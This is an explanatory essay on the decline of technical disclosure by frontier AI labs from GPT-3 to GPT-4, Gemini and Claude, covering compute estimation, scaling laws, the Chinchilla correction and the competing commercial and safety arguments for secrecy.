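# Declining technical disclosure by frontier AI labs and its effect on outside risk assessment

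## What labs published before 2023 and what outsiders learned from it

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models among the most capable of their time. The best known are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Until about 2022, the leading labs usually published a research paper with each major language model, and readers could learn the model's size, what data it was trained on and how much computation the training used. In March 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* omitted all of this, and most other frontier labs came to withhold the same facts.

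Technical disclosure means publishing how a lab built a model: its architecture, parameter count, data, training compute, hardware, training method and training loss. Safety disclosure means publishing which dangers the lab tested the model for, what it found and what it did about them. A lab can publish a lot of one and very little of the other. Both inform outside risk assessment, in which people who do not work for the developer judge how dangerous its models are or soon will be.

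Outsiders want to know how fast AI is progressing, how dangerous a particular model is, and whether its safeguards work. To measure the pace of progress, they need comparable figures for a series of models over several years, which technical disclosure supplies. To judge danger, they need tests of what the model can do, with enough detail to trust the results. Safeguards are even harder to assess, because outsiders have to attack them or see records of how they performed.

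Four groups ask these questions. Academics study how models behave and check published results. Forecasters extrapolate from past models to future ones. Regulators decide which models to regulate and whether companies are complying. Invited evaluators test a model by arrangement with its developer, often before its public release. Some organisations belong to more than one group. Epoch AI, for example, both checks published research and tracks trends for forecasting.

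### The GPT-3 paper

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the GPT-3 paper, is the fullest example of the older practice at OpenAI. It described a model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts. That was ten times as many as any earlier model of the same general design.

A language model like GPT-3 processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. In pretraining, the first and usually broadest stage of training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters over a very large body of data so that the true next token becomes more probable. Loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so lower is better.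 Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is easier to interpret. On the Penn Treebank, an old collection of test text, GPT-3 reached a perplexity of 20.5, which means it was on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely continuations. GPT-2, OpenAI's model from the year before, had scored 35.8.

Post-training refers to the stages after pretraining that shape what a model does and draw out its abilities. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rank a model's answers and further training rewards answers like the ones they preferred. The GPT-3 described in the 2020 paper had no post-training. A description of its pretraining was therefore nearly a complete account of how it was made, which is no longer true of any leading model.

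"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 GPT-3 paper by Brown and colleagues, listed the architecture of eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The largest had 96 layers, each 12,288 units wide, and could take in 2,048 tokens at a time. The paper gave batch sizes, learning rates and optimiser settings, and named the hardware (V100 chips in a Microsoft cluster). It also reported that filtered web pages from the Common Crawl archive made up 60% of the training mix, a second web collection 22%, two sets of books 8% each and Wikipedia 3%. Readers could work out that GPT-3 went through Wikipedia 3.4 times and saw less than half of the filtered Common Crawl. But the paper identified the two book collections only as "internet-based", and lawyers and scholars have had reason to want more detail.

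Finally, the paper plotted loss against compute for the eight models and six much smaller ones. A few months earlier, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) had reported that loss falls as a power law in model size, in data and in training compute. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same percentage. A fitted formula like this is called a scaling law. Some of the trends in the earlier paper held across more than seven orders of magnitude, and Brown and colleagues found that the trend with compute continued for another two orders of magnitude with only small deviations. This was the most valuable part of the paper for forecasters, because they could use the trend to estimate the loss of models that nobody had yet trained.

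### Working out training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For models like GPT-3, anyone can estimate it from two published numbers:

C = 6ND

Here C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, when the model processes the token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training then runs back through the network to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, adding about four more.

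For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens:

C = 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3.00 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

Brown and colleagues reported in an appendix that training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ operations. Readers could check this by multiplying six operations by 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10²³. The results differ slightly because Brown and colleagues used a more exact parameter count of 174.6 billion. A machine performing a million billion operations per second would need almost ten years to do this. The formula ignores attention, the operation by which a model relates tokens to one another, which Brown and colleagues estimated was typically under 10% of the total for the models they considered.

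So the formula is approximate, but an outsider needs only N and D to use it. Without one of them it gives nothing.

### Gopher and Chinchilla

A lab with a fixed amount of compute can use it for a bigger model or for more data. Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of it into model size. For ten times the compute, they suggested a model 5.5 times as large trained on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Labs followed this advice, and by 2021 the largest models had up to 530 billion parameters, while most of them were still trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

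A DeepMind team then corrected Kaplan and colleagues' estimate of how to divide compute between model size and training data. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, a lab should train a model about 3.2 times larger on about 3.2 times as many tokens. They attributed the disagreement partly to Kaplan's team using the same token count and learning-rate schedule for every model, which made shorter training runs look worse than they would have with a schedule of the right length. Later researchers also pointed out that Kaplan's team had left the embedding layers, which turn tokens into numbers, out of its parameter counts. Outsiders could investigate the disagreement only because both teams had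 published their methods.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute budget as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion. The table compares both with GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing NLG, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia. The last column gives training compute calculated as C = 6ND.

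| Model | Parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | Tokens per parameter | 6ND (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.15 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.04 × 10²³ |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.59 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.88 × 10²³ |

The shortcut comes out about an eighth too low for Gopher and 2% too high for Chinchilla, which is good enough for most purposes.

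Chinchilla beat the other three on most tests. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%. Readers needed both the parameter count (N) and the number of training tokens (D) to see why the smaller model did better. A reader would have ranked Chinchilla last of the four by parameter count alone, and below Megatron-Turing NLG by compute alone.

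In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted on average that the best MMLU score would reach 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla passed that figure about fifteen months early. Published papers had not made the forecast accurate, but they quickly showed that it was wrong and offered an explanation.

This work produced a practical rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is best only for reaching the lowest training loss on a fixed training budget. A company that expects to serve many users may prefer a smaller model trained for much longer, since smaller models are cheaper to run. Nobody can therefore safely infer an undisclosed model's size by applying the ratio to its training compute.

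### Finding an error in a published figure

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best balance between size and data by three methods. They found the lowest loss that any of their runs had reached at each level of compute. They compared models of different sizes at nine fixed compute budgets. And they fitted one formula to the final losses of all the runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by limited data. A, B, E, α and β are fitted constants.

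The formula was widely used, but with the constants in the paper it implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, while the other two methods, and Chinchilla itself, pointed to about 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) investigated the discrepancy in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They worked at Epoch AI and had no access to DeepMind's records, and DeepMind had not released a table of its training runs. But DeepMind had published a scatter plot in which each dot was a run, with its position showing the model's size and compute and its colour showing the loss. Besiroglu and colleagues converted the figure into a format that lists every dot's coordinates and colour, then used those to calculate each run's size, compute and loss. They recovered about 240 of the 400-odd runs, with losses accurate to about 0.01.

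The published constants fitted these points badly because of rounding and an error in the fitting. The paper printed the data exponent β as 0.28, but comments left in its source file gave 0.2849, and at 100 billion tokens the rounding inflates the data penalty by about 13%. DeepMind had also reported that an exponent governing the best model size lay between 0.454 and 0.455. An interval that narrow would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and the team had probably carried out fewer than 500. After Besiroglu and colleagues published their first version, a lead Chinchilla author explained that the team's program had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of summing them, which made it stop searching too soon.

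With the fit redone, the formula agrees with the other two methods, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. The new constants also show that Gopher was trained on too little data for its size. Its size penalty is 0.050 and its data penalty is 0.132, with a predicted loss of 2.00. Chinchilla's penalties are nearly equal, at 0.081 and 0.075, and its predicted loss is 1.97. The two models scored more than seven points apart on MMLU despite a difference of only 0.03 in predicted loss. Outsiders interpreting a loss figure therefore have to consider that small changes in loss can go with large changes in what a model can do.

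The correction did not overturn DeepMind's main finding. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the original method under various changes and found that its guidance held. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) reports a new extraction from another figure in DeepMind's paper. The resulting interval was again more than forty times wider than DeepMind's, and the central estimate stayed near 0.50. For *Cerebras-GPT* (2023), an earlier team fitted a curve to points it had estimated, by eye or with software, from a Chinchilla figure. The team then trained its own models on a public dataset and found that 20 tokens per parameter was nearly optimal there too.

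Outside checking worked here, but slowly: the mistake stayed in the literature for two years. A table of results would probably have exposed it sooner, but a figure was enough. If DeepMind had published only its conclusions, nobody outside the company could have found the mistake.

### What the papers said about danger

Most readers used the disclosed facts in simpler ways. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a survey of the field, compared GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 570 gigabytes of text with GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters, and adapted a chart from the GPT-3 paper to show accuracy rising with model size. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) describes an expert workshop where participants reasoned from the same numbers. They found it remarkable that new abilities had appeared just from enlarging the model and its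 dataset, and several correctly expected the trend to continue in much larger models.

Brown and colleagues gave evidence of mixed quality on how dangerous GPT-3 was. The strongest came from a fake news experiment, which asked people to tell short news articles by GPT-3 from articles by human journalists. Participants identified the output of a deliberately bad model 86% of the time, but their accuracy for the full GPT-3 was 52%, barely better than guessing. The paper described the recruitment, the articles and the statistics, so another team with access to the model could have repeated the study. Readers had to take the assessment of actual misuse on trust. OpenAI staff had watched online forums and consulted professional threat analysts, and reported that they had seen few experiments and no successful deployments by low- and mid-skill actors since 2019.

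Brown and colleagues also wrote openly about a problem that affects every benchmark score. If test questions appear in the training data, a model may remember the answers. They had tried to remove such overlaps, but a bug left some in place and retraining would have cost too much. They therefore rescored GPT-3 on the questions with no detected overlap, and most scores hardly changed. They marked two doubtful results with an asterisk and dropped several language-modelling tests because the training data contained nearly all of the material. With this information, an academic could decide how much weight to give each score.

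None of this provided a method for predicting dangerous abilities. Scaling laws forecast loss, but no one had a formula for working out from a model's loss what it would be able to do. OpenAI acknowledged in a November 2026 post on its pretraining record that it was not at all clear in advance which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Technical disclosure before 2023 was therefore strong evidence about the pace of progress but weak evidence about danger, and weaker still about safeguards, which were mostly outside the model.

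### The limits of the earlier openness

Labs withheld some technical information even before 2023. OpenAI began doing so in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2. *Better language models and their implications* gave the model's size and described its training data as 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, but OpenAI declined to release the dataset, the training code or the full version's weights (a model's trained parameters). OpenAI said it withheld them because people might use GPT-2 to produce misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It also quoted its 2018 charter, which had predicted that safety and security concerns would "reduce our traditional publishing in the future".

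OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model was controversial. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) set out a case for release, while The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company on the ground that researchers have to consider how others will use what they publish. OpenAI released the model in stages during 2019: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, 2019). By the time OpenAI published the code and weights of the final version, other developers had released larger models.

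Evidence from the nine months partly supported both sides. Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing misuse but minimal evidence of anyone carrying it out, though they could not rule out activity by governments or other skilled groups. Meanwhile, a student at the Technical University of Munich and a group at Brown University had independently reproduced GPT-2. The Munich student decided not to publish, but the Brown group went ahead. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that once OpenAI had described the model and released smaller versions, keeping the largest one secret could not stop a motivated actor. This conclusion weakens the case for withholding weights after a full description, but it gives anyone who believes the model is dangerous more reason to withhold the description.

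Staged release also produced an early form of invited evaluation. OpenAI gave the larger models to four research partners under a legal agreement, or let them draw samples through a secure interface. Cornell University studied whether people believed generated disinformation, the Middlebury Institute studied use by extremists, the University of Oregon tested for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detection. OpenAI chose the partners, which was an obvious weakness. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report on models of this type, proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access, partly so that auditors would not appear to risk losing it by publishing unflattering results. In 2019, OpenAI had urged governments to monitor the spread and capabilities of such systems more systematically. At that point, anything regulators learned about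 how a model was built came mainly from the same papers everyone else read.

OpenAI published a full technical paper on GPT-3 but kept the model's weights closed. Customers could use the model only through an API, an interface that sends their text to OpenAI's servers and returns a reply. This is black-box access, meaning that users cannot see the weights, the training or any internal record. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for the API: sales would fund its research, the models were too large for most organisations to run, and the company could cut off an abusive customer, which it could not do once weights were in circulation. The last is a serious reason to withhold weights, but it has little bearing on whether to publish a parameter count.

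Restricted access to GPT-3 still limited outside research. OpenAI reported tens of thousands of applications to its academic access programme and said it was starting with a very limited number of researchers. Its main safeguards for GPT-3 were reviewing proposed uses and terminating harmful ones. OpenAI did both internally, so outsiders could not observe how well they worked. In September 2020 OpenAI also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products.

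Technical disclosure declined with GPT-3.5, the series behind the first ChatGPT. OpenAI did not announce the series before it launched the chatbot in late 2022 (AIwire, 2022), and described it as a set of models trained on text and code from before the last quarter of 2021. In its launch post for ChatGPT, OpenAI explained the post-training step by step but said little about the underlying pretrained model except that training had finished in early 2022 on Microsoft's Azure computers. It did not follow with a paper like the one on GPT-3. OpenAI published a loss figure for GPT-3.5 in November 2026.

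The lack of documentation led researchers into at least one clear mistake. In 2022 many of them were studying text-davinci-002, a GPT-3.5 model on the API, and wrongly attributed its tendency to give nearly the same answer repeatedly, with great confidence, to RLHF. OpenAI had not used RLHF on that model. The explanation was plausible, and the mistake mattered because RLHF was becoming a standard way of making models follow human wishes. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, the researcher who had popularised the claim described discussing it with dozens of people over several months without anyone objecting. The only public hint was a side note on OpenAI's website, which said that the API models used a "similar but slightly different" method and promised details later.

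OpenAI then released an index of its models, which showed that it had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on human-written examples and on model outputs that human raters had given top marks. The earlier explanation of the model's behaviour no longer held, although the observations did. The cause remained unclear, because the highly rated outputs might themselves have come from models trained with RLHF. One commenter suggested comparing several of OpenAI's models to find out. Another replied that this would be hard because outsiders had basically no way of telling what data OpenAI had trained those models on.

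## The GPT-4 report and the reasons given for withholding

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 together with the 98-page *GPT-4 Technical Report*. Most of what OpenAI disclosed about how it built the model is in one short paragraph. GPT-4 is a Transformer, the design behind almost all large language models. OpenAI pretrained it to predict the next token, using publicly available data and data licensed from other companies, and then fine-tuned it with RLHF. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size or other features of its design, which chips and how much compute it had used, or how it had assembled the data and run the training. In 2020 it had published almost all of the same kinds of details about GPT-3.

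OpenAI gave its reasons in half a sentence, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4". It did not explain which reason applied to which withheld detail. It also promised further technical details to additional third parties, whom it did not name, who would advise it on how to weigh those two concerns against the scientific value of openness.

Without parameter or token counts, outsiders could not use C = 6ND to calculate GPT-4's training compute. They also could not tell how much a bigger model, more data and better methods each contributed to the improvement over GPT-3.5. OpenAI's staff would discuss this only in general terms. Kahn (2023) interviewed several of them for the Fortune article *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*. One, Jakub Pachocki, thought the model's larger size and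 larger pretraining dataset partly explained why it made fewer factual errors, but he gave no figures for either.

### What OpenAI did publish

The most novel part of the report was a successful forecast. OpenAI trained a series of small models with the same methods as GPT-4, each using at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a scaling law to their final losses:

L(C) = aC^b + c

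L and C again stand for loss and training compute. The constant b is negative, and c is the loss that would remain however much compute a lab used. OpenAI made its prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any partial results from it, and the final loss was very close to the prediction. OpenAI measured loss on its internal code, which it had kept out of the training data.

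OpenAI then tried to predict something closer to an ability. HumanEval is a set of programming problems in which a model has to write short Python functions that pass automatic tests. From models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI fitted a second power law:

−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^−k

The left side is an average over problems, and it falls towards zero as a model improves. A problem contributes 2.3 if the model solves it in one attempt out of ten, and 0.1 if the model solves it in nine out of ten. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training finished. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group, which OpenAI plotted, and almost as accurate for the others, except the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

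This was an advance on forecasting loss alone. But the method works only for problems that the small models already solve occasionally, because OpenAI needed a pass rate to extrapolate from. It cannot forecast abilities that small models lack completely, which include many of the abilities people worry about. OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities remained hard to predict. One example was Hindsight Neglect, a test of whether a model judges a gamble by its odds or by how it turned out. Several earlier models had done worse on it as they got larger, and GPT-4 reversed the trend.

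OpenAI also published many test scores. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam, around the 90th percentile of human test takers, while GPT-3.5 had scored 213, around the 10th. On MMLU it got 86.4%, against 70.0% for GPT-3.5. It was much weaker at competitive programming. Its rating on the contest site Codeforces was below the 5th percentile, and it solved 3 of 45 hard problems on the practice site Leetcode. The pretrained model did as well on average as the fine-tuned one on the multiple-choice exam questions, so OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's exam ability came mainly from pretraining, the stage about which it had published least.

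OpenAI reported on contamination of its tests, as it had for GPT-3. It scored each exam with and without the questions that had appeared in the training data, and reported the lower score. It also disclosed that parts of BIG-bench, a large benchmark, had accidentally got into the training data, and it left BIG-bench out of its results. Readers had to trust these checks because nobody else could search a dataset that OpenAI had not described.

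OpenAI attached a system card to the report, a document describing a model's tested abilities, its risks and its safeguards. The card covered risks such as bias, disinformation, privacy, cybersecurity and the proliferation of weapons, and described how outside experts had tried to make the model misbehave. It also included some technical detail. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which grades developers on their openness, quoted a passage on how OpenAI had used classifiers and a word list to filter erotic text out of the pretraining data (Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI*, 2024). Overall, OpenAI published more about GPT-4's risks than it had about GPT-3's, but much less about how the model was built.

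### A scaling curve without units

The loss forecast resembles the graphs in the GPT-3 paper that forecasters had found so useful. But OpenAI normalised the compute axis so that GPT-4's training compute equals 1, which removed most of the graph's value to forecasters. A model trained with a hundredth as much compute appears at 0.01.

To see what this hides, let C₄ be GPT-4's training compute in FLOP and let x be another model's compute as a fraction of it. Then C = C₄x, and the scaling law becomes:

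L = a(C₄x)^b + c = (aC₄^b)x^b + c

A reader can work out b, c and the product aC₄^b from the graph, but not a and C₄ separately. With an illustrative b of −0.1, a is 251 times the product if GPT-4 used 10²⁴ FLOP and 398 times the product if it used 10²⁶ FLOP. Both cases give the same curve, so a reader cannot use the graph to choose between compute estimates that differ by a factor of 100. OpenAI normalised the HumanEval graph in the same way.

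The other axis, which showed loss, was not much more useful to outsiders. OpenAI measured loss on private code, so no other developer could test its own model on the same text and add it to the graph. Outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI got more out of each unit of compute than DeepMind did. A team at Epoch AI could later reconstruct DeepMind's Chinchilla runs from a published figure because that figure gave model sizes and compute in absolute units.

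With b and c, a reader could still estimate how much further the loss on OpenAI's code would fall if the company used the same methods with ten times GPT-4's compute. But the reader would not know how many chips that would take, what it would cost or when anyone could afford it, all of which are needed to forecast AI progress.

The graph did show outsiders that OpenAI could accurately forecast its own models' loss, but it did not enable them to make such forecasts themselves. OpenAI wrote that accurately predicting future capabilities was important for safety, and that it hoped registering predictions before large training runs would become a common goal in the field.

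### PaLM 2, Gemini and Claude

Google announced PaLM 2 in May 2023, two months after GPT-4, and Gemini 1.0 in December. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July 2023 and Claude 3 in March 2024. The table compares what the companies published about four of these models.

| | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 | Gemini 1.0 | Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Withheld | Withheld | Smallest two models only (1.8 and 3.25 billion) | Withheld |
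| Training tokens | Withheld | Withheld | Method of choosing the number, but no number | Withheld |
| Training compute | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| Hardware | Owner only (Microsoft Azure) | Chip type | Chip types, but no count | Cloud providers |
| Training data | "Publicly available" and licensed | Size and most details withheld | Kinds of data, without proportions | Kinds of data, without proportions |

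PaLM 2 shows the change most clearly because Google had been open about its predecessor. Google disclosed that the first PaLM, from 2022, had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens. TechCrunch found that Google's PaLM 2 announcement gave no parameter count and few technical details beyond the software framework and the type of chip. Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president at DeepMind, told reporters that larger models were not always better. DeepMind had already shown this with Chinchilla, but it had published that model's parameter and token counts.

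Google's *Gemini* (2023) covers technical matters at greater length than the GPT-4 report but is about as unhelpful for calculating compute. Google gave parameter counts only for the two Nano models, designed for phones and similar devices. For the largest models, it wrote that it had chosen the number of training tokens by the approach in the Chinchilla paper. If that meant roughly 20 tokens per parameter, then D = 20N and the compute formula becomes C = 120N². A reader who knew either the model's size or its compute could then calculate the other, but Google published neither. It trained Gemini Ultra, the largest model, on a "large fleet" of its TPUv4 chips in several data centres, but did not give the number of chips or the length of the run.

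Google also tested how training data affects scores on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. After a hundred extra training steps on web extracts that corresponded to HellaSwag's training set, Gemini Ultra scored 96.0%, above the 92.3% that Google had measured for GPT-4. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* lists Gemini Ultra's normal score as 87.8%, though with a different number of worked examples in the prompt. Google concluded that such results depend on what is in the pretraining data. Neither Google nor OpenAI described its data in any detail, so outsiders could not judge how much of a gap between their models came from ability and how much from similar material in training.

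Anthropic's documents followed the same pattern. For Claude 3, the company named its cloud providers (Amazon and Google) and its software frameworks, and described the data as a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, private data from third parties, work by paid contractors and text it had generated itself. It explained its post-training in more detail, including the written principles it used. In *Model reporting and information sharing*, Anthropic had endorsed model cards as a way to share information about a model's training data, purpose, limits and performance, and promised one with every future release. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which scored ten developers on what they disclosed, nevertheless gave Claude 2 zero for both data and compute. The practice continued with Claude 4. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes a passage about web crawling from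 that model's system card that closely resembles the one for Claude 3.

GPT-4 and PaLM 2 did only slightly better than Claude 2 in the 2023 index, each scoring 20% for data and 14% for compute. In the May 2024 edition, GPT-4 earned one of seven points for compute because OpenAI had identified Microsoft Azure as the hardware's owner. On risks, however, GPT-4 had tied for the highest score of the ten models in 2023.

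Other frontier labs withheld much the same facts after GPT-4, but the sequence alone does not establish that they were following OpenAI. ChatGPT's success had given all of them a stronger commercial reason for secrecy, and OpenAI had published little about GPT-3.5 before the GPT-4 report. The change was also not universal. Meta, which released Llama 2 for download in July 2023, scored 100% in the index for basic facts about the model and 57% for compute.

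### The case for withholding

James Vincent interviewed Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founder, the day after the launch for the Verge article *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*. Sutskever said that GPT-4 had taken almost everyone at OpenAI a very long time to develop, and that many companies wanted to do the same thing. A detailed paper would have saved those companies much of the work by showing them which choices succeeded. A lab building a large model has to choose its size, data, training schedule and hundreds of settings, and each bad choice can waste an expensive training run.

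Economists have a standard argument for letting inventors keep some secrets. The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied it to AI in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). Ideas are easy to copy, so a firm that cannot keep its ideas secret captures only part of their value and has less reason to pay for research. A temporary monopoly raises prices, but its profits may fund more innovation in the long run. OpenAI had already argued that selling access to GPT-3 would pay for its research, and the argument applies to research on safety as well as research on bigger models.

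Bostrom was more concerned about the effect of openness on a race to build very advanced AI. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and more of them end up close to the front. Suppose a lab builds a powerful system and then needs six months to make it safe. If it is a year ahead, it can do that work and keep its lead, but if it is only a few weeks ahead, it may have to choose between skipping the work and letting a less careful competitor overtake it. The same problem arises if safeguards make a system slower or less capable. Having more competitors near the front also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards. On this view, secrecy gives a careful leader more time to make its system safe. Anthropic used a related argument in 2026 to defend removing evidence from an outside evaluator's report, saying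 that the evidence could speed up other developers.

The third part of the case is about misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. Researchers who favoured openness after GPT-2 had often borrowed their reasoning from computer security, where publishing a flaw usually makes everyone safer eventually. Shevlane and Dafoe pointed out that this works because attackers could probably have found the flaw themselves, a programmer can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the problem completely, and software updates deliver it to millions of machines.

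AI misuse tends to lack these features. Shevlane and Dafoe cited a case in which criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The fraud relied on people recognising one another by voice, which a software update cannot fix. Detection tools are of limited help because attackers can train their systems to evade them. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases in AI, and more often than in computer security. They also rejected the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and said researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

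This argument gets stronger as models become more capable. Sutskever told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", but he expected that to change, because at some point it would be quite easy to do a great deal of harm with such models. Bostrom's paper suggests why it might not have worked for OpenAI to stay open until then. A lab gives up relatively little by being open early, since most of what it publishes will have spread anyway by the time it matters, and it could in principle close up later. But a culture of openness may take root, or the company may make commitments it cannot easily abandon, so a lab that expects to need secrecy has some reason to start early.

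Publishing only the harmless facts is also difficult in practice because readers can combine them. Readers can get a good estimate of compute, parameters or tokens from the other two. They can also make a rough estimate of compute from the energy a training run consumed, if they can guess the type of chip. A lab that wants to protect one number may therefore have to withhold several.

### Replies to the case

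Outsiders cannot tell commercial motives from safety motives, because both lead a company to withhold the same facts. Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, was unusually frank about the company's motives. He also told Fortune that the secrecy was primarily about competition, and presented safety mainly as a reason for secrecy in the future. The GPT-4 report had listed the two reasons side by side. Vincent raised a third possible motive, the risk of lawsuits over copyrighted training data. Sutskever answered that training data was technology and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the parameter count. He did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could state definitively that the data contained no pirated material.

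If publishing GPT-4's training method would have helped a hostile government, withholding it was useful even if OpenAI's motive was selfish. The motive still matters because outsiders have to decide how far to trust the company's judgement about what to withhold. A company worried only about misuse could share the details in confidence with a body that was neither a competitor nor likely to misuse them. OpenAI's promise to consult third parties was a step in that direction, but it let OpenAI choose the advisers. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told The Verge that OpenAI's reasons were good but that individual companies should not be making these decisions.

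Commercial pressure can also push a company towards openness. Sutskever said of OpenAI's earlier policy of sharing, "Flat out, we were wrong", and predicted that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was unwise. Less than two years later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was "on the wrong side of history" about being open with its technology, and favoured publishing more of its research. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'* (2025) linked this to competition from DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that had released a strong model for anyone to download.

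Critics also doubt that secrecy keeps technical details from rivals for long. Bostrom noted that ideas spread between labs when staff and interns move, and Silicon Republic (2023), covering the criticism, pointed out that former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic. Details also leak. Days after the PaLM 2 launch, CNBC reported from internal documents that Google had trained the model on 3.6 trillion tokens, more than four times as many as the first PaLM. Unofficial figures for GPT-4 circulated later in 2023.

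If competitors learn the important facts anyway, withholding them mainly affects academics, regulators and the public, who cannot hire a lab's engineers. This argument is plausible, but nobody has measured how much rivals learn by hiring engineers or how quickly. Even a delay of several months may benefit a leading lab considerably, both commercially and, on Bostrom's argument, for safety. The CNBC leak informed the public as well as Google's rivals, though readers could not check the number.

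The facts labs withhold also differ greatly in how much they would help anyone. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Who falls in that zone depends on what is published. A scientific insight mostly helps skilled teams that were already close to finding it. Code helps less skilled people, and a model's weights help those who cannot afford to train one.

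The misuse argument is much narrower when applied to the GPT-4 report. To use a detailed account of the training method, someone would need the money and chips for a very large training run but lack the expertise to work out the method themselves. Some companies and governments fit that description, but a fraudster needs only the finished model, and OpenAI began selling access to that on launch day. Concern about misuse is therefore a reasonable ground for withholding weights, code and detailed methods, especially from states, but it gives little reason to withhold a total such as training compute.

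A competitor could have used GPT-4's compute total to judge whether its own methods were less efficient. That has some commercial value, but to reproduce the model the competitor would still have had to assemble the data, keep thousands of chips working together and get the post-training right. A parameter count is more sensitive commercially, because it helps rivals estimate what each answer costs to produce. The data mixture and training settings would help most in reproducing the model. OpenAI withheld all of these details, despite their different sensitivity. A company can earn the point for compute in the Stanford index by stating its total to just one significant figure.

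Google's choices with Gemini suggest that labs do not consistently withhold the information that would help rivals most. Google published an account of how it kept a very large training run going. It held spare copies of the model's state in memory so that training could resume quickly after a failure, and it replayed calculations to find chips that were silently making errors. The share of time that its largest job spent on useful work rose from 85% to 97%. A competitor planning a similar run might well prefer those details to a parameter count. Publishing can also help labs recruit. Bostrom observes that good researchers want to build reputations and prefer employers who let them publish.

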